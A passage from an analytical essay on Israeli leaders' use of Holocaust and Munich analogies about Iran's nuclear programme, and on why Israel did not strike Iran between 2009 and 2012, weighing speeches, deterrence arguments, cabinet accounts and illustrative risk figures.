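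Israeli politicians of several parties compared Iran's leaders to Hitler. Shimon Peres likened the ruling clerics to him in May 2005, before Ahmadinejad won the presidency. In 2006, Ehud Olmert called Ahmadinejad a psychopath and compared him to Hitler. Dowty (2009), in *Iran and the bomb*, quotes Reuven Rivlin, the speaker of parliament, as saying that this time Hitler "has a beard and speaks Persian". In the United States, Malcolm Hoenlein, a leading Jewish communal official, gave speeches titled "Is It 1938 Again?" in 2007 and "Is It 1939?" in 2009, according to MERIP's *The Left, the Jews and Defenders of Israel* (2012).

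In *Fear and Insecurity*, Leslie (2019) argues that Israeli leaders constructed this fear of Iran and that Netanyahu exploited two events in particular, Ahmadinejad's election and Israel's failures in the 2006 Lebanon war. Iran's nuclear programme was much older than the public alarm, which supports his argument. But the threats that politicians quoted had really been made, and in polls that Dowty cites, between 66 and 82 per cent of Israelis believed that Iran would use a bomb to try to destroy Israel.

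### Three speeches to foreign audiences

In September 2009 Ahmadinejad addressed the United Nations General Assembly, days after again calling the Holocaust a lie. Netanyahu spoke the next day. He held up the minutes of the Wannsee conference, where Nazi officials planned the extermination of the Jews in January 1942, and construction plans for Auschwitz-Birkenau signed by Heinrich Himmler. After each he asked whether it was a lie. He also listed the relatives his wife's family had lost in the Holocaust. He then turned to Iran's nuclear programme. In the official text, *General Debate of the 64th General Assembly* (Netanyahu, 2009), he calls "the marriage between religious fanaticism and the weapons of mass destruction" the greatest threat facing the world.

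The documents refuted what Ahmadinejad had said about the Holocaust, but they had no bearing on what Iran would do with a bomb. Netanyahu left his listeners to make that connection. *Netanyahu hits back at Iran's Holocaust claims*, an Associated Press report, interpreted his remarks as tacitly comparing the world's treatment of Iran with its failure to stop Hitler in time.

In March 2012 Netanyahu spoke in Washington to AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobby in the United States. Some commentators were arguing that a military strike on Iran would be ineffective and would provoke an even more vindictive response. Netanyahu said that he had read these arguments before, in letters from 1944 that he kept in his desk (The Jerusalem Post's *Excerpts from PM's AIPAC speech*). The World Jewish Congress had asked the American government to bomb Auschwitz. John J. McCloy, the assistant secretary of war,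 refused, writing that bombing would divert aircraft needed elsewhere, was "of such doubtful efficacy" that it was not worth the resources, and might provoke more vindictive action by the Germans (Israel National News).

Speakers had usually invoked the Holocaust to describe the threat. Netanyahu now used it against people who thought a strike would fail or do too much harm. The letters show that officials can use such objections as excuses, but the objections may still be sound in another case. In the summer of 1944 the Germans were already murdering every Jew they could reach, so an attack could hardly have provoked them to do worse. In 2012 Iran had no bomb, and both American and Israeli intelligence thought it had not decided to build one, a decision that an attack could have prompted.

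Netanyahu adapted the rest of the speech to his hosts. JTA's *Netanyahu's speech* (2012) notes that he used President Barack Obama's wording when he spoke of stopping Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, rather than the capability to make them. Netanyahu also said that 2012 was not 1944 and that the American government had changed.

By March 2015 Obama was close to an agreement that would limit Iran's programme in return for sanctions relief, and Netanyahu went to Congress to oppose it. He recalled the Book of Esther, in which a Persian viceroy plots to kill the Jews, and warned of "another attempt by another Persian potentate to destroy us". He also greeted Elie Wiesel, who was in the gallery. Common Dreams noted that he had stopped saying "existential threat" in his American speeches after several Mossad chiefs had publicly objected to the phrase. But the day before he addressed Congress,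 he had told AIPAC that the deal could threaten Israel's survival, according to the official summary of *PM Netanyahu's speech at the AIPAC Policy Conference*.

The speech to Congress came two weeks before an Israeli election, which Netanyahu won, so he was speaking to Israeli voters as well. But in all three speeches he also asked foreigners to isolate Iran, threaten it or reject a deal with it. Dowty pointed out in 2009 that Israeli leaders had a strong incentive to make an attack look inevitable, because that made other governments more willing to impose sanctions. The campaign succeeded in getting sanctions but failed to stop the agreement that Iran and six powers concluded in July 2015.

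### Did Iran's leaders mean it?

Calling Iran another Nazi Germany implies that Iran means what it says, that nobody can deter it, that concessions only encourage it, that other countries will not help the Jews, and that delay is fatal.

The evidence that Iran's leaders wanted Israel gone is strong. They said so for more than thirty years and armed groups that attacked Israelis. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, called Israel a cancerous tumour. John Baird, then Canada's foreign minister, reminded an interviewer that Hitler had written *Mein Kampf* long before he took power. People who had dismissed Hitler's threats were wrong, and Menachem Begin had applied that lesson to Egypt in the 1960s.

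It is less clear that Iran's leaders intended to kill Israel's people. Ağdemir notes that the translation of Ahmadinejad's most famous sentence is in serious doubt. A more literal version is that the regime occupying Jerusalem must vanish from the page of time. In the same speech he cited the fall of the Shah and of the Soviet Union, neither of which involved exterminating a population. Ahmadinejad also lacked Hitler's power, since Khamenei controlled the armed forces and had the last word on the nuclear programme. Shlomo Ben-Ami, a former Israeli foreign minister, thought the antisemitic speeches were meant mainly for Arabs, so that Iran could present its growing strength as a threat to Israel and not to them.

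Iran also had a Jewish minority and did not try to exterminate it. The American Council for Judaism's *A Tale of Two Claims* argues that an Iranian president who hated Jews as such would have persecuted the Jews in Iran before challenging a nuclear power. This is good evidence against a racial doctrine like Hitler's, which the Nazis applied first to Germany's own Jews. But a government can tolerate a small Jewish community and still want to destroy a Jewish state. The historian Robert Wistrich, answering critics in The Jerusalem Post's *Deadly comparisons*, said he had never claimed that Iran's rulers and the Nazis were identical. He saw a similarity between two apocalyptic forms of antisemitism, one directed at the Jews of Europe and the other at the Jewish state.

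### Could Israel deter a nuclear-armed Iran?

The historian Bernard Lewis gave the best-known argument that deterrence would fail. In a Wall Street Journal article in August 2006, he accepted that mutual assured destruction had restrained the Soviet Union, whose leaders wanted to survive. He argued that Ahmadinejad and his followers believed that the end of the world was near and that death in it would take them to paradise, so the prospect of retaliation might attract them. He suggested, though only as a possibility worth bearing in mind, that Iran might choose 22 August, a date with religious significance that year, for some dramatic act, but none took place that day.

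A day without an attack proves little, because Iran had no bomb to use. But Iran's leaders had already shown in their war with Iraq that they weighed the consequences of fighting. In 1988 Khomeini accepted a ceasefire because the war was exhausting his country, though he compared the decision to drinking poison. Walter Laqueur, a historian who replied to Dowty, thought that Iran's rulers wanted above all to dominate their region and would not sacrifice that ambition. He worried more that they might attack through a client and hope nobody would trace it to them. Daniel Kurtzer, a former American ambassador to Israel whom Leslie quotes, said that even if Iran got a bomb, "it would not waste it on Israel".

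Dowty thought the historical parallels that Israelis left out were revealing. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons against Iran, but when he fired Scud missiles at Israel in 1991 he put no chemicals in them, presumably because he feared the response. Israeli officials seldom mentioned this. They discussed the Cold War mainly to explain why it was different, arguing that Israel and a nuclear-armed Iran would lack forces that could survive a first strike, reliable command systems and any agreed rules of conduct. These arguments are better than Lewis's because they do not depend on Iran's leaders being mad, and two governments that want to survive can still blunder into a nuclear war.

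Netanyahu was not consistent. At AIPAC in 2012, he ruled out containment and said that Israel would not let those who sought its destruction have the means to achieve it (*PM Netanyahu at AIPAC Conf 2012*). But in a 2007 interview, cited by Ağdemir, he had considered what Israel should do if Iran got the bomb. He said that deterrence against "lunatics" had to be absolute, and that they had to know Israel would hit them so hard that they would lose any desire to harm it, which implies that they could be deterred.

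A stronger argument against relying on deterrence is that a few nuclear bombs could destroy a country as small as Israel. In a January 2007 article imagining an Iranian attack, the Israeli historian Benny Morris wrote that four or five missiles would be enough to end the state, and that the men who fired them would never see their victims. The Daily Beast's *What's Right About the Holocaust Analogy* (2012) makes the same point about the coastal plain between Tel Aviv and Haifa, where much of the population lives. Naftali Bennett, Netanyahu's former chief of staff, admitted that the Nazi analogy had weak points but said that two bombs on the Tel Aviv area and one on Jerusalem would still be "a form of annihilation". On this view, Israel could not accept even a small chance that Iran would use a bomb, because it could not recover from an attack.

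The strike threshold rests on this reasoning, which is sound but limited. Small risks also accumulate. If a nuclear-armed Iran had a 1% chance of attacking each year, the chance of an attack within thirty years would be about 26%.

But the risk depends both on whether Iran builds a bomb and on whether it would then use it, and a strike affects both. Suppose, with invented figures, that Iran left alone has a 40% chance of building a bomb and a 2% chance of using one if it does. The risk of a nuclear attack is then 0.8%. If bombing cuts the chance of building to 30% but makes Iran's leaders so vengeful that the chance of use doubles to 4%, the risk rises to 1.2%. Anyone who finds a 0.8% risk intolerable also has to take seriously the possibility that a strike would increase it.

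In July 2008, Morris called in The New York Times for a conventional strike on Iran, while predicting that it might fail. As Rosenberg complained in *Those obscene Holocaust analogies*, Morris was prepared to use nuclear weapons if it did. His horror at the prospect of millions of Israelis being killed had led him to accept killing a great many Iranians, based on a forecast of what their government might do.

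According to the Daily Beast column, Iran could also ruin Israel without launching an attack, because the mere existence of an Iranian bomb would frighten off investors and immigrants and persuade many Israelis to leave. This is more likely than a nuclear attack but much less terrible, since people who emigrate are alive and some of them may return. Combining the likelihood of this lesser harm with the severity of a second Holocaust exaggerates the expected loss.

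### Munich and the nuclear agreement

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia, in exchange for a promise of peace. Within six months he occupied Prague. Israeli leaders had drawn comparisons with Munich before applying them to Iran. In October 2001, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon warned the United States not to appease the Arabs at Israel's expense and said Israel would not be Czechoslovakia. At Yad Vashem in April 2015, two weeks after negotiators agreed the outline of the Iran deal, Netanyahu said the most important lesson of the Second World War was that democracies must not ignore the ambitions of tyrannies (*Holocaust Remembrance Day Address by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu at Yad Vashem*).

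As evidence that Iran took advantage of weakness, the Daily Beast column lists the bombing of Israel's embassy in Buenos Aires in 1992, the capture of British servicemen in 2007, and help for guerrillas fighting Americans in Iraq and Afghanistan. None of the victims responded forcefully, much as nobody had stopped Hitler from rearming. Yet in most of these cases Iran worked through others or denied involvement, which suggests that it did fear retaliation.

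Iran was also far weaker than Germany, which by 1938 was one of the strongest industrial and military powers in the world. The Israeli historian Moshe Zimmermann told Ginsburg, in *What we talk about when we talk about Hitler* (2012), that Iran "will never be Germany" and lacked the means. The Daily Beast counters that a nuclear weapon makes a weak country the equal of a strong one. That is a good reason to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but it means Iran without one was not yet comparable to Hitler's Germany.

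The Munich agreement and the 2015 nuclear deal also differed in their terms. At Munich the democracies handed over an ally's fortifications, which made Germany stronger at once. In 2015 Iran gained money but had to give up most of its enriched uranium and admit more inspectors. Netanyahu's best objection was that the main limits would expire within ten to fifteen years, leaving Iran free to build a much larger programme. This argument was serious and did not depend on the comparison with the 1930s.

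### Auschwitz in 1944 and the twelfth hour

Supporters of the comparison thought that the refusal to bomb Auschwitz mattered because Israel might be abandoned again. JTA's *On Iran, Auschwitz is relevant* (2012) recalls how Abba Eban, the foreign minister in 1967, described the world before that year's war as divided between those seeking Israel's destruction and those who would do nothing to prevent it. In a speech to parliament in January 2012, Netanyahu asked whether the world had truly learned the lessons of the Holocaust (*Netanyahu at Knesset on Holocaust 2012*).

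In 1944 the Jews had no state, army or government to speak for them. By 2012 Israel had one of the strongest air forces in the world and, nearly everyone believed, nuclear weapons. The United States and Europe had also imposed severe sanctions on Iran, and Obama had said that he would not let it get a bomb. Israelis could reasonably doubt that promise. The Daily Beast column criticises Obama for restraining Israel and denying it the bunker-busting bombs and tanker aircraft it needed, and concedes that Israel could not destroy the programme on its own. Israel therefore still depended on others to attack the programme, but it could already deter Iran or delay the programme by other means.

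Netanyahu and his critics agreed that Israel was strong. "Today we have an army," Netanyahu said at Yad Vashem in April 2012, meaning that Israel was able to act. Ehud Barak, his defence minister, had said in 2009 that "Israel is not European Jewry" but a regional superpower that nobody would dare to destroy. If Barak was right, Israel's strength, the most important difference from 1944, was a reason to trust deterrence and not hurry to strike.

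Netanyahu cited Ze'ev Jabotinsky, the founder of his political movement, on the danger of delay. In the Yad Vashem speech, *Yom Hashoah 2012* (Netanyahu, 2012), he quoted Jabotinsky's 1938 warning to the Jews of Warsaw that a volcano was about to erupt and that they had very little time. He also quoted the writer Sholem Asch, who had called such talk disgraceful. Most of the people who ignored Jabotinsky were dead within a few years. Jabotinsky was right about the danger, but he was telling Jews to leave Poland, and his warning does not show that preventive war is the answer.

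The deadlines given for Iran have repeatedly proved wrong. Rabin's three to seven years ran out by 2002 at the latest. In July 2008 Morris wrote that Israel would almost certainly attack within four to seven months, but it did not. Between 2007 and 2009, the year to which Hoenlein compared the present advanced by only one. Hitler went to war less than a year after Munich, but nearly nine years after Netanyahu declared that it was 1938, Iran still had no bomb. Supporters of the warnings can reply that sabotage and sanctions slowed the programme, and that alarm helped bring about the sanctions. That would justify the warnings, but not the claim that force was the only way to act in time.

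### Netanyahu's defence and his critics

In the Yad Vashem speech, Netanyahu said that some people preferred him not to call a nuclear Iran an existential threat because the phrase spread panic, even if it was true. He asked whether they had lost faith in Israelis, who had not panicked when David Ben-Gurion told them the truth in 1948 or when Levi Eshkol did in 1967. His account of 1967 is weak, since much of the public was terrified. To those who thought that comparisons belittled the Holocaust, he replied that keeping silent about people who wanted to destroy millions of Jews belittled it more. He said a prime minister had a duty as well as a right to mention the Holocaust.

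This is a fair answer to anyone who would ban the comparison altogether, but most of Netanyahu's critics had other objections. Tzipi Livni, an opposition leader who had helped to authorise the Syrian raid, thought such rhetoric inappropriate for a government, and the former chief of staff Dan Halutz said that it scared the whole nation (The Express Tribune). Zehava Gal-On, leader of the left-wing Meretz party, said that "not every enemy is Hitler and not every problem is Auschwitz" (The Jerusalem Post, *Opposition blasts PM's Holocaust comparisons*, 2012). The Shalom Hartman Institute's *When Metaphor Fails* accepts that a nuclear Iran would threaten the Jewish people, but rejects the comparison as emotional manipulation that avoids the real issues.

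Elie Wiesel, a Holocaust survivor, told the Israeli newspaper Globes in 2012 that Iran was a danger but that he compared nothing to the Holocaust. He said that only Auschwitz was Auschwitz and that comparisons work in both directions. People who hear that the killing in Bosnia was another Auschwitz may conclude that Auschwitz was only another Bosnia. His attendance at Netanyahu's speech to Congress three years later is consistent with this, because one can share Netanyahu's alarm about Iran and still dislike his analogy.

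Avraham Burg, a former speaker of the Israeli parliament, focused more on Israel than on Iran. In *The Holocaust Is Over; We Must Rise from Its Ashes* (2008), he described Israel's security policy, with its "fears and paranoia", as a product of the Holocaust. He wanted Israelis to free themselves from the trauma and trust in their future. His diagnosis may well be accurate, but a cabinet cannot use it to determine how many centrifuges Iran has or what Iran will do with them.

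Ben-Ami made the political case against the comparison in 2010, in an essay that the German website Qantara published as *The Abuse of History*. He thought Netanyahu's analogy mattered only because Netanyahu would decide whether to attack. He worried about the precedent of Begin, who compared Arafat with Hitler during the disastrous Lebanon war of 1982. He wrote that Israel had to decide whether it was a regional superpower or a ghetto waiting for a pogrom. Ben-Ami still considered a nuclear Iran dangerous, and expected it to drive Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Turkey to seek bombs of their own. He also thought that sanctions would not restrain Iran, which was too pessimistic.

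Some respected authorities supported the comparison. Yad Vashem, which usually dislikes Holocaust comparisons, told Ginsburg that an unprecedented event had become a precedent and could happen again. Aharon Appelfeld, a novelist and survivor, said he heard the same notes of annihilation as in his childhood. Efraim Zuroff, who hunted Nazi war criminals, said Begin had been wrong to call Arafat Hitler because powerless antisemites should not be likened to Nazis, but Iran was a state trying to acquire nuclear weapons. Zuroff's test is better than most, since it at least requires the enemy to be able to carry out its threats.

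Politicians, generals, scholars and survivors have publicly criticised this use of Holocaust memory, so Ağdemir is wrong to conclude that doing so is "almost impossible". His claim that Netanyahu persuaded most Israelis that Iran was an existential threat is better supported. But the audience also has to support the extraordinary measure, and according to the Daily Beast column, a poll in March 2012 suggested that most Israelis opposed a strike at that time.

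Some senior officials even denied that the threat was existential. Ephraim Halevy, a former director of the Mossad, said in 2011 that Iran was far from posing an existential threat and that the growing radicalism of ultra-Orthodox Jews was a greater risk to Israel. Tamir Pardo, the serving director, said that even a nuclear-armed Iran would not necessarily threaten Israel's existence. Common Dreams groups Pardo's predecessor, Meir Dagan, with them because he said in 2012 that Israel faced no existential threat. But Ağdemir quotes Dagan as agreeing with Netanyahu that a nuclear-armed Iran would be an existential threat. The two statements are compatible, since Iran did not have nuclear weapons in 2012.

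The careers of Israel's leaders do not support Rosenberg's argument that once people accept the possibility of another Holocaust, they have no alternative but to act, however extreme the action. Peres spoke of a "threat of extermination" in 2010 and repeatedly compared Iran to Hitler, but doubted that attacking Iran would do any good. Dagan thought that an Iranian bomb would endanger Israel's existence, but publicly opposed a strike. Barak called the comparison with Germany absurd in a 2009 book, but by 2012 he was Netanyahu's closest ally in arguing for bombing Iran.

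## Why Israel did not strike Iran in 2009–2012

Between 2009 and 2012 Israeli leaders called Iran an existential threat more forcefully than ever, yet Israel did not attack it. These years are the hardest case for the view that existential framing leads to force. Lupovici (2016), in *Securitization climax*, points out that Israelis had already accepted in the 1990s that Iran's nuclear programme threatened their existence. Such an issue often loses its existential status over time, but leaders sometimes use dramatic means to bring it to a new peak, which Lupovici calls a climax, to justify stronger exceptional measures than before. He places this peak in Netanyahu's second government, particularly in 2012. Yehuda Ben Meir's account in INSS's *The Israeli Public Debate on Preventing a Nuclear Iran* supports that date, saying that debate about an attack reached "unprecedented proportions" that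 year.

Lupovici's definition does not specify which stronger measures the leaders want. By the end of 2012 Iran faced severe sanctions on its oil and its central bank, but Israel had not attacked. Whether Netanyahu and his defence minister, Ehud Barak, had succeeded depends on what they wanted, and even people who worked closely with them were unsure what that was.

### Three plans to attack

Much of the story comes from two broadcasts on Israel's Channel 2. In November 2012 the investigative programme Uvda reported on a 2010 order to prepare for war. In August 2015 the channel played recordings of Barak talking to his biographers. He tried to stop the broadcast but, according to GantNews, confirmed to CNN that the recordings were authentic.

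According to the Uvda report, as summarised in *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint*, Netanyahu and Barak ordered the armed forces in 2010 to "P-Plus", a state of readiness for war. Chief of staff Gabi Ashkenazi, Mossad director Meir Dagan and domestic security service head Yuval Diskin objected at once. Dagan told Netanyahu and Barak that they were probably about to go to war illegally, since only the cabinet could make that decision. Ashkenazi said that air strikes would be "a strategic mistake" because they might start a war, according to The Conversation's *How Israel's military stopped Netanyahu attacking Iran*.

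Barak gave two versions of this episode. On Uvda he said that the order did not mean an attack was likely, and denied that a chief of staff's opposition could prevent the government from authorising one. Ynet's *Barak* reports that in the recordings he says that he, Netanyahu and the foreign minister, Avigdor Lieberman, wanted to take a plan to the cabinet but could not get a positive answer from Ashkenazi. In practice this was close to a veto, because the three men could hardly ask ministers to approve an attack if the chief of staff was going to tell them that he had already said no.

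The recordings also give a different reason for Ashkenazi's opposition. In the Jewish Journal's summary of them, he says that the army is not prepared. More training and equipment could remove that objection, but not the objection that a strike would be a strategic mistake. Barak may not be a fair witness here, because he and Ashkenazi had clashed so often that the police were investigating their relationship, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Why did Barak leak details of Iran attack plans*.

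All three objectors left office during 2011, much as Begin's most formidable opponents had left before the vote on Osirak. Benny Gantz, the new chief of staff, said that the army could carry out an attack, and set out the limitations and risks. Barak says that Netanyahu then assured him that Moshe Ya'alon and Yuval Steinitz, two of an inner group of eight ministers, supported an attack. But when the generals described the difficulties, including possible casualties, to the eight, both men backed away "right in front of our eyes", according to Barak. He thought that if they had stayed firm, five or six ministers would have been in favour and the full cabinet might have approved an attack.

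Both ministers questioned this account, according to CBN News' *Former Israeli DM*. It embarrassed them because by 2015 they had a reputation for militancy towards Iran, and it embarrassed Netanyahu because it portrays him as unable to gauge his ministers' support. Reports of the recordings also differ on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Ehud Barak* dates the two leaders' approval of the plan to 2009 or 2010, while Ynet and The Jewish Chronicle date the ministers' decisive refusal to 2011.

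Barak says Israel abandoned its 2012 plan because it clashed with a joint exercise with the United States (Dawn's *Israel planned to attack Iran three times in recent years*). That was probably not the whole reason, because in January of that year he had himself called off a joint exercise planned for May, telling the Americans that Israel was discussing a strike.

### The zone of immunity

Barak argued that Israel should act soon, before it lost the ability to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon. In November 2011 he began saying that Iran's programme would enter a "zone of immunity" in "probably three-quarters" of a year. Iran was dispersing its nuclear sites and protecting them better, above all at Fordow, a fortified enrichment plant near the city of Qom. Once enough of the programme was beyond the reach of Israeli bombs, he argued, Iran could build a weapon whenever it chose.

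The deadline applied only to Israel, because the United States had heavier bombs and the aircraft to carry them, and could destroy Fordow long after Israel had lost the chance. The American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, told Barak that Israel could give the Iranians only "a black eye", whereas the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". Sobelman (2018), in *Restraining an Ally*, shows that the two governments also meant different things by a nuclear threshold. Israel wanted to stop Iran from becoming able to build a bomb quickly, while President Barack Obama wanted to stop it from building one. Their views on when to act could therefore differ by years, even though both considered an Iranian bomb intolerable.

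Barak did not trust Obama, or any other American president, to act against Iran when the time came. He told Obama that there were "no future contracts in statesmanship", and that an American leader would decide according to American interests at the time. He thought that stopping Iran was a vital interest for Israel but only an important one for the United States.

Barak's worry about relying on the Americans was reasonable, but a larger danger does not make it more reasonable. Suppose, with invented figures, that an Israeli strike would remove 30% of the risk and an American one 80%, and that Israel would lose its own chance to strike by waiting. If a catastrophe would be so bad that the drawbacks of either strike hardly matter, waiting is better whenever the chance that the Americans will act is above 37.5%. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe doubles the value of both choices, so the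 threshold stays at 37.5%. Barak therefore needed evidence about what the Americans would do, and comparing Iran with Nazi Germany could supply it only by suggesting that nobody ever comes to the aid of the Jews.

Most of Netanyahu's opponents disputed the timing and the remedy more than the danger. Ephraim Halevy, the former Mossad director, accepted that a nuclear Iran would be a grave matter, but thought that constant references to the Holocaust made Israel sound fragile. Amos Yadlin, who had helped to persuade Olmert to bomb the Syrian reactor, thought that some Arab governments might welcome an attack on Iran. But in September 2012 he warned that Israel's "legitimacy battery is almost empty" and that it had to stop quarrelling with Washington before it attacked. Dagan, however, thought the government was exaggerating the threat itself.

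In October 2012 the Mossad reported, in a document leaked more than two years later, that Iran was not yet doing the work needed to produce a weapon. This is consistent with Barak's deadline, which was for the last effective Israeli strike and could fall years before the first Iranian bomb. But his deadline was harder to check than Begin's in 1981, because engineers would load Osirak's fuel on a particular day, whereas Iran would become immune to an Israeli strike one site at a time.

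Barak's nine months ran out in August 2012. In September, according to several accounts that Sobelman cites, he told Rahm Emanuel, a confidant of Obama, that he no longer favoured a strike, but did not tell Netanyahu. He may have concluded that it was too late to strike. The Americans had also given him a reason to wait by improving their bunker-busting bomb and showing him what it could do. Barak later wrote that by 2012 they had munitions "we couldn't dream of", though he remained highly sceptical that Obama would use them.

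In September 2012 Netanyahu postponed his own deadline, telling the United Nations that Iran's programme would reach the critical stage the following spring or summer. Many people understood this as a gesture to Obama before the American election. If they were right, the new date had little to do with Iran's nuclear progress.

### An argument in public

Very few people usually take part in Israeli decisions about war, and the public argues about them afterwards, but the argument about a strike on Iran came first. Zohar (2014), in *An Exploration of Critical Discourse*, studied five Israeli news outlets from January 2011 to November 2012 and found growing dissent from Netanyahu's description of Iran. He calls this a contested or incomplete securitization. Describing a threat as existential is supposed to take an issue out of ordinary politics, but in this case it drew more people into the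 debate.

Former security chiefs led the dissent. On his last day at the Mossad, in January 2011, Dagan summoned journalists and attacked the government's threats of military action. That May he told a conference in Jerusalem that bombing Iran would be a "stupid thing", and in 2012 he repeated his case on American and British television. Uri Saguy, a former head of Military Intelligence, compared Netanyahu and Barak to someone who lights a fire and then demands that others put it out. Halevy said he was appalled to hear leaders speak as though Israel had no army and Auschwitz might happen again. After the crisis passed, Diskin said that Netanyahu and Barak had both put "personal, opportunistic interests" first.

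The dissenters drew some criticism for speaking out. Yadlin called Dagan's conduct unethical and said he should have resigned if he felt so strongly. He complained that Israel had spent a fortune trying to penetrate Iran's programme while Dagan was letting Tehran follow Israel's own deliberations for free. The columnist Ari Shavit feared that the dissenters would make Israel's threat less credible and so reduce the pressure for sanctions. These critics accused the dissenters of indiscretion, a much milder charge than appeasement, and did not silence them.

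Supporters of an attack used Holocaust memory openly. In March 2012 Israel Hayom, a newspaper close to Netanyahu, gave its main headline to a column by its editor, Amos Regev, calling for a strike. The paper printed the photograph of Israeli jets over Auschwitz beside it. But in a February poll of 600 people, which *Israel's Security Nexus as Strategic Restraint* cites, 62.9 per cent opposed attacking without American support.

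While the public debate widened, only Netanyahu and Barak knew what the government intended. They made ministers sign an additional secrecy agreement that forbade even off-the-record briefings about Iran. Yaakov Amidror, the national security adviser, said that nothing leaked because "the ministers knew nothing". Dan Meridor, the minister responsible for intelligence, spent days and nights with the intelligence chiefs trying to work out what was going to happen. Amidror's remark is hard to reconcile with Barak's account of eight ministers hearing a detailed plan, unless Amidror meant that they did not know what the two leaders would finally do.

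When ministers discussed an attack, they seem to have demanded good evidence that it would work. By Barak's account, Ya'alon and Steinitz drew back after hearing about casualties and complications. He does not suggest that they had stopped believing Iran was dangerous, so in the terms of securitization theory they accepted the threat but rejected the measure proposed to counter it.

### Generals, allies and aircraft

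If Barak's recorded account is right, no plan reached the cabinet in 2010 because of Ashkenazi's refusal. That cannot have been the reason in 2011, since his successor, Gantz, said the army was capable of a strike and the ministers still refused to approve one. The generals influenced that meeting mainly by telling politicians what could go wrong. In July 2012 the newspaper Yediot Aharonot reported that the serving military and intelligence chiefs unanimously opposed a unilateral strike. They included Gantz and Tamir Pardo, who had succeeded Dagan at the Mossad. The newspaper's sources were American, and the US government was publicising such opposition, but Barak later confirmed that the chiefs were against a strike.

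The United States worked hard to stop an Israeli attack. In December 2011 Panetta stressed in public that Israel needed to work with the United States (Shalom 2011, *Israeli-American Strategic Coordination regarding an Israeli Operation against Iran*). Senior American officials then visited Israel about every two weeks, on the theory that Israel would not attack while the vice-president was on his way. Sobelman quotes Gary Samore, an Obama adviser, as saying that stopping the Israelis became in some ways a more immediate aim than stopping Iran. General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he did not want to be "complicit" in an Israeli strike.

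Washington had objected to a strike for years but had never threatened to abandon Israel or reassess the alliance. Its opposition mattered most when Israelis cited it in their own arguments against a strike. Dagan feared that Israel would face retaliation without American diplomatic support. In August 2012 President Shimon Peres said it was clear that "we can't do it alone". Allison and Feldman (2012), in *Why Netanyahu Backed Down*, recommended that the United States combine a firm commitment to Israel's security with a clear statement of its own interests, and stressed the value of contact between the two countries' security officials.

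American objections mattered so much partly because Israel's military option was poor. Eight aircraft had destroyed Osirak in less than 90 seconds. Iran, by contrast, had many sites, some fortified, and they were so far away that each aircraft would have had little time over its target. Iran had probably also planned for an attack and could have repaired much of the damage. Dempsey said that an Israeli strike would "delay but probably not destroy" the programme. Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, was likely to retaliate.

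In the Syrian illustration, with a loss of 100, a quiet and reliable plan lowered the strike threshold to about 2%. Suppose that attacking Iran would do Israel harm of 10 on the same scale and remove 30% of the risk. With the same loss, the threshold would be 33%. To lower it to the Syrian level through rhetoric alone, Netanyahu would have had to persuade his colleagues that the loss was 1,500.

These figures are invented, but they suggest why leaders might speak most about annihilation when they do not end up striking. Olmert had a good plan in 2007 and little need to frighten anyone, while Netanyahu and Barak needed more help making the case for a poor one. If leaders invoke annihilation most when the practical case for a strike is weak, Olmert's silence and the later speeches of 2012 do not show that existential claims have no effect. Such claims may have brought Israel closer to an attack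 than its military prospects justified.

### Was it a bluff?

All this assumes that Netanyahu and Barak wanted to attack. They may instead have been trying to frighten other governments into imposing sanctions. Israel was demanding that the United States cripple Iran's economy with sanctions and make a believable threat of force. To get either, Israel needed Washington to think that it might act alone.

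Barak and Netanyahu encouraged that belief with real preparations. In 2011 they ordered the army and the Mossad to be ready to attack within 15 days. Barak knew that American intelligence was watching the air force rehearse. He refused to promise Panetta even 24 hours' warning, but promised enough notice to keep American soldiers out of danger. Yet in the same month he told Israeli army radio that a decision to attack was "very far off". An Israeli military analyst later reported that some of the alerts were meant to push the Americans and Europeans to put more pressure on Iran.

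Pardo never found out whether the 15-day order was sincere. In later remarks that Sobelman quotes, he said he had had doubts all along, but that a prime minister could not give such an order merely as a drill. If it was a deception, he said, only one or two people can have known, and everyone else was being "duped". Amidror believed the leaders were serious. Neither man's impression is good evidence of whether the order was sincere, because Barak knew that some of the security chiefs spoke to their American counterparts every day, so anyone trying to bluff Washington would have had to bluff them too.

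The best evidence against a bluff is the meeting of the eight ministers. Al-Monitor (2015) concluded from the recordings that Netanyahu preferred a military solution to peaceful means. A leader who is only bluffing has little reason to seek votes in a secret meeting, and a yes vote would leave him without an excuse for not attacking. Barak also says a Netanyahu confidant proposed in the summer of 2012 that Israel attack two weeks before the American election, when Obama would feel obliged to support Israel or at least not criticise it. But Barak is the source for both accounts. He later said the preparations were all real, but that this "doesn't necessarily mean that we would have done it".

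The two leaders probably wanted to attack if their colleagues agreed, and were content with sanctions on Iran if they did not. The same preparations served both aims, so they did not have to choose until late. William Burns, then the American deputy secretary of state, wrote that officials in Washington feared Israel was trying to force Obama into an American strike, with tougher sanctions as its second-best outcome.

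The campaign succeeded in getting sanctions. In December 2011 the US Senate voted unanimously to penalise Iran's central bank and oil trade, and the European Union soon imposed an oil embargo. Iran's crude oil exports fell by 60 per cent. Burns thought that Obama would have imposed such measures anyway, but perhaps a year later. American diplomats also used the prospect of an Israeli attack to persuade China, India and others to cooperate.

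The officials whom Sobelman interviewed attribute this haste mainly to the fear of a strike and say little about the Holocaust. The existential claim may still have added to this fear, because an attack with such poor prospects was more believable from a government that thought its survival was at stake. If so, the claim influenced foreign governments more than it influenced the ministers whose votes were needed for an attack.

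The threat of an Israeli attack also pushed the United States towards an agreement with Iran that Netanyahu did not want. Burns, who helped open secret talks with Iran, said the growing signs of an attack made the Obama administration keener to try diplomacy. Dagan likewise blamed Netanyahu's threats for sending the Americans in search of an agreement. They reached one in 2015, and Netanyahu called it a "historic mistake".

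## Experiments on Holocaust reminders and support for force

Psychologists can use volunteers to test whether thinking about the Holocaust affects support for force, although nobody can repeat the Israeli ministers' meeting of 2011 without any thought of the Holocaust to see whether the same two men back away. They remind a randomly chosen group of the Holocaust, or of death in general, give everyone else a neutral topic, and then ask all of them about attacking an enemy. Since chance alone decides who receives the reminder, any difference in the answers that is too large to be luck must come from the reminder.

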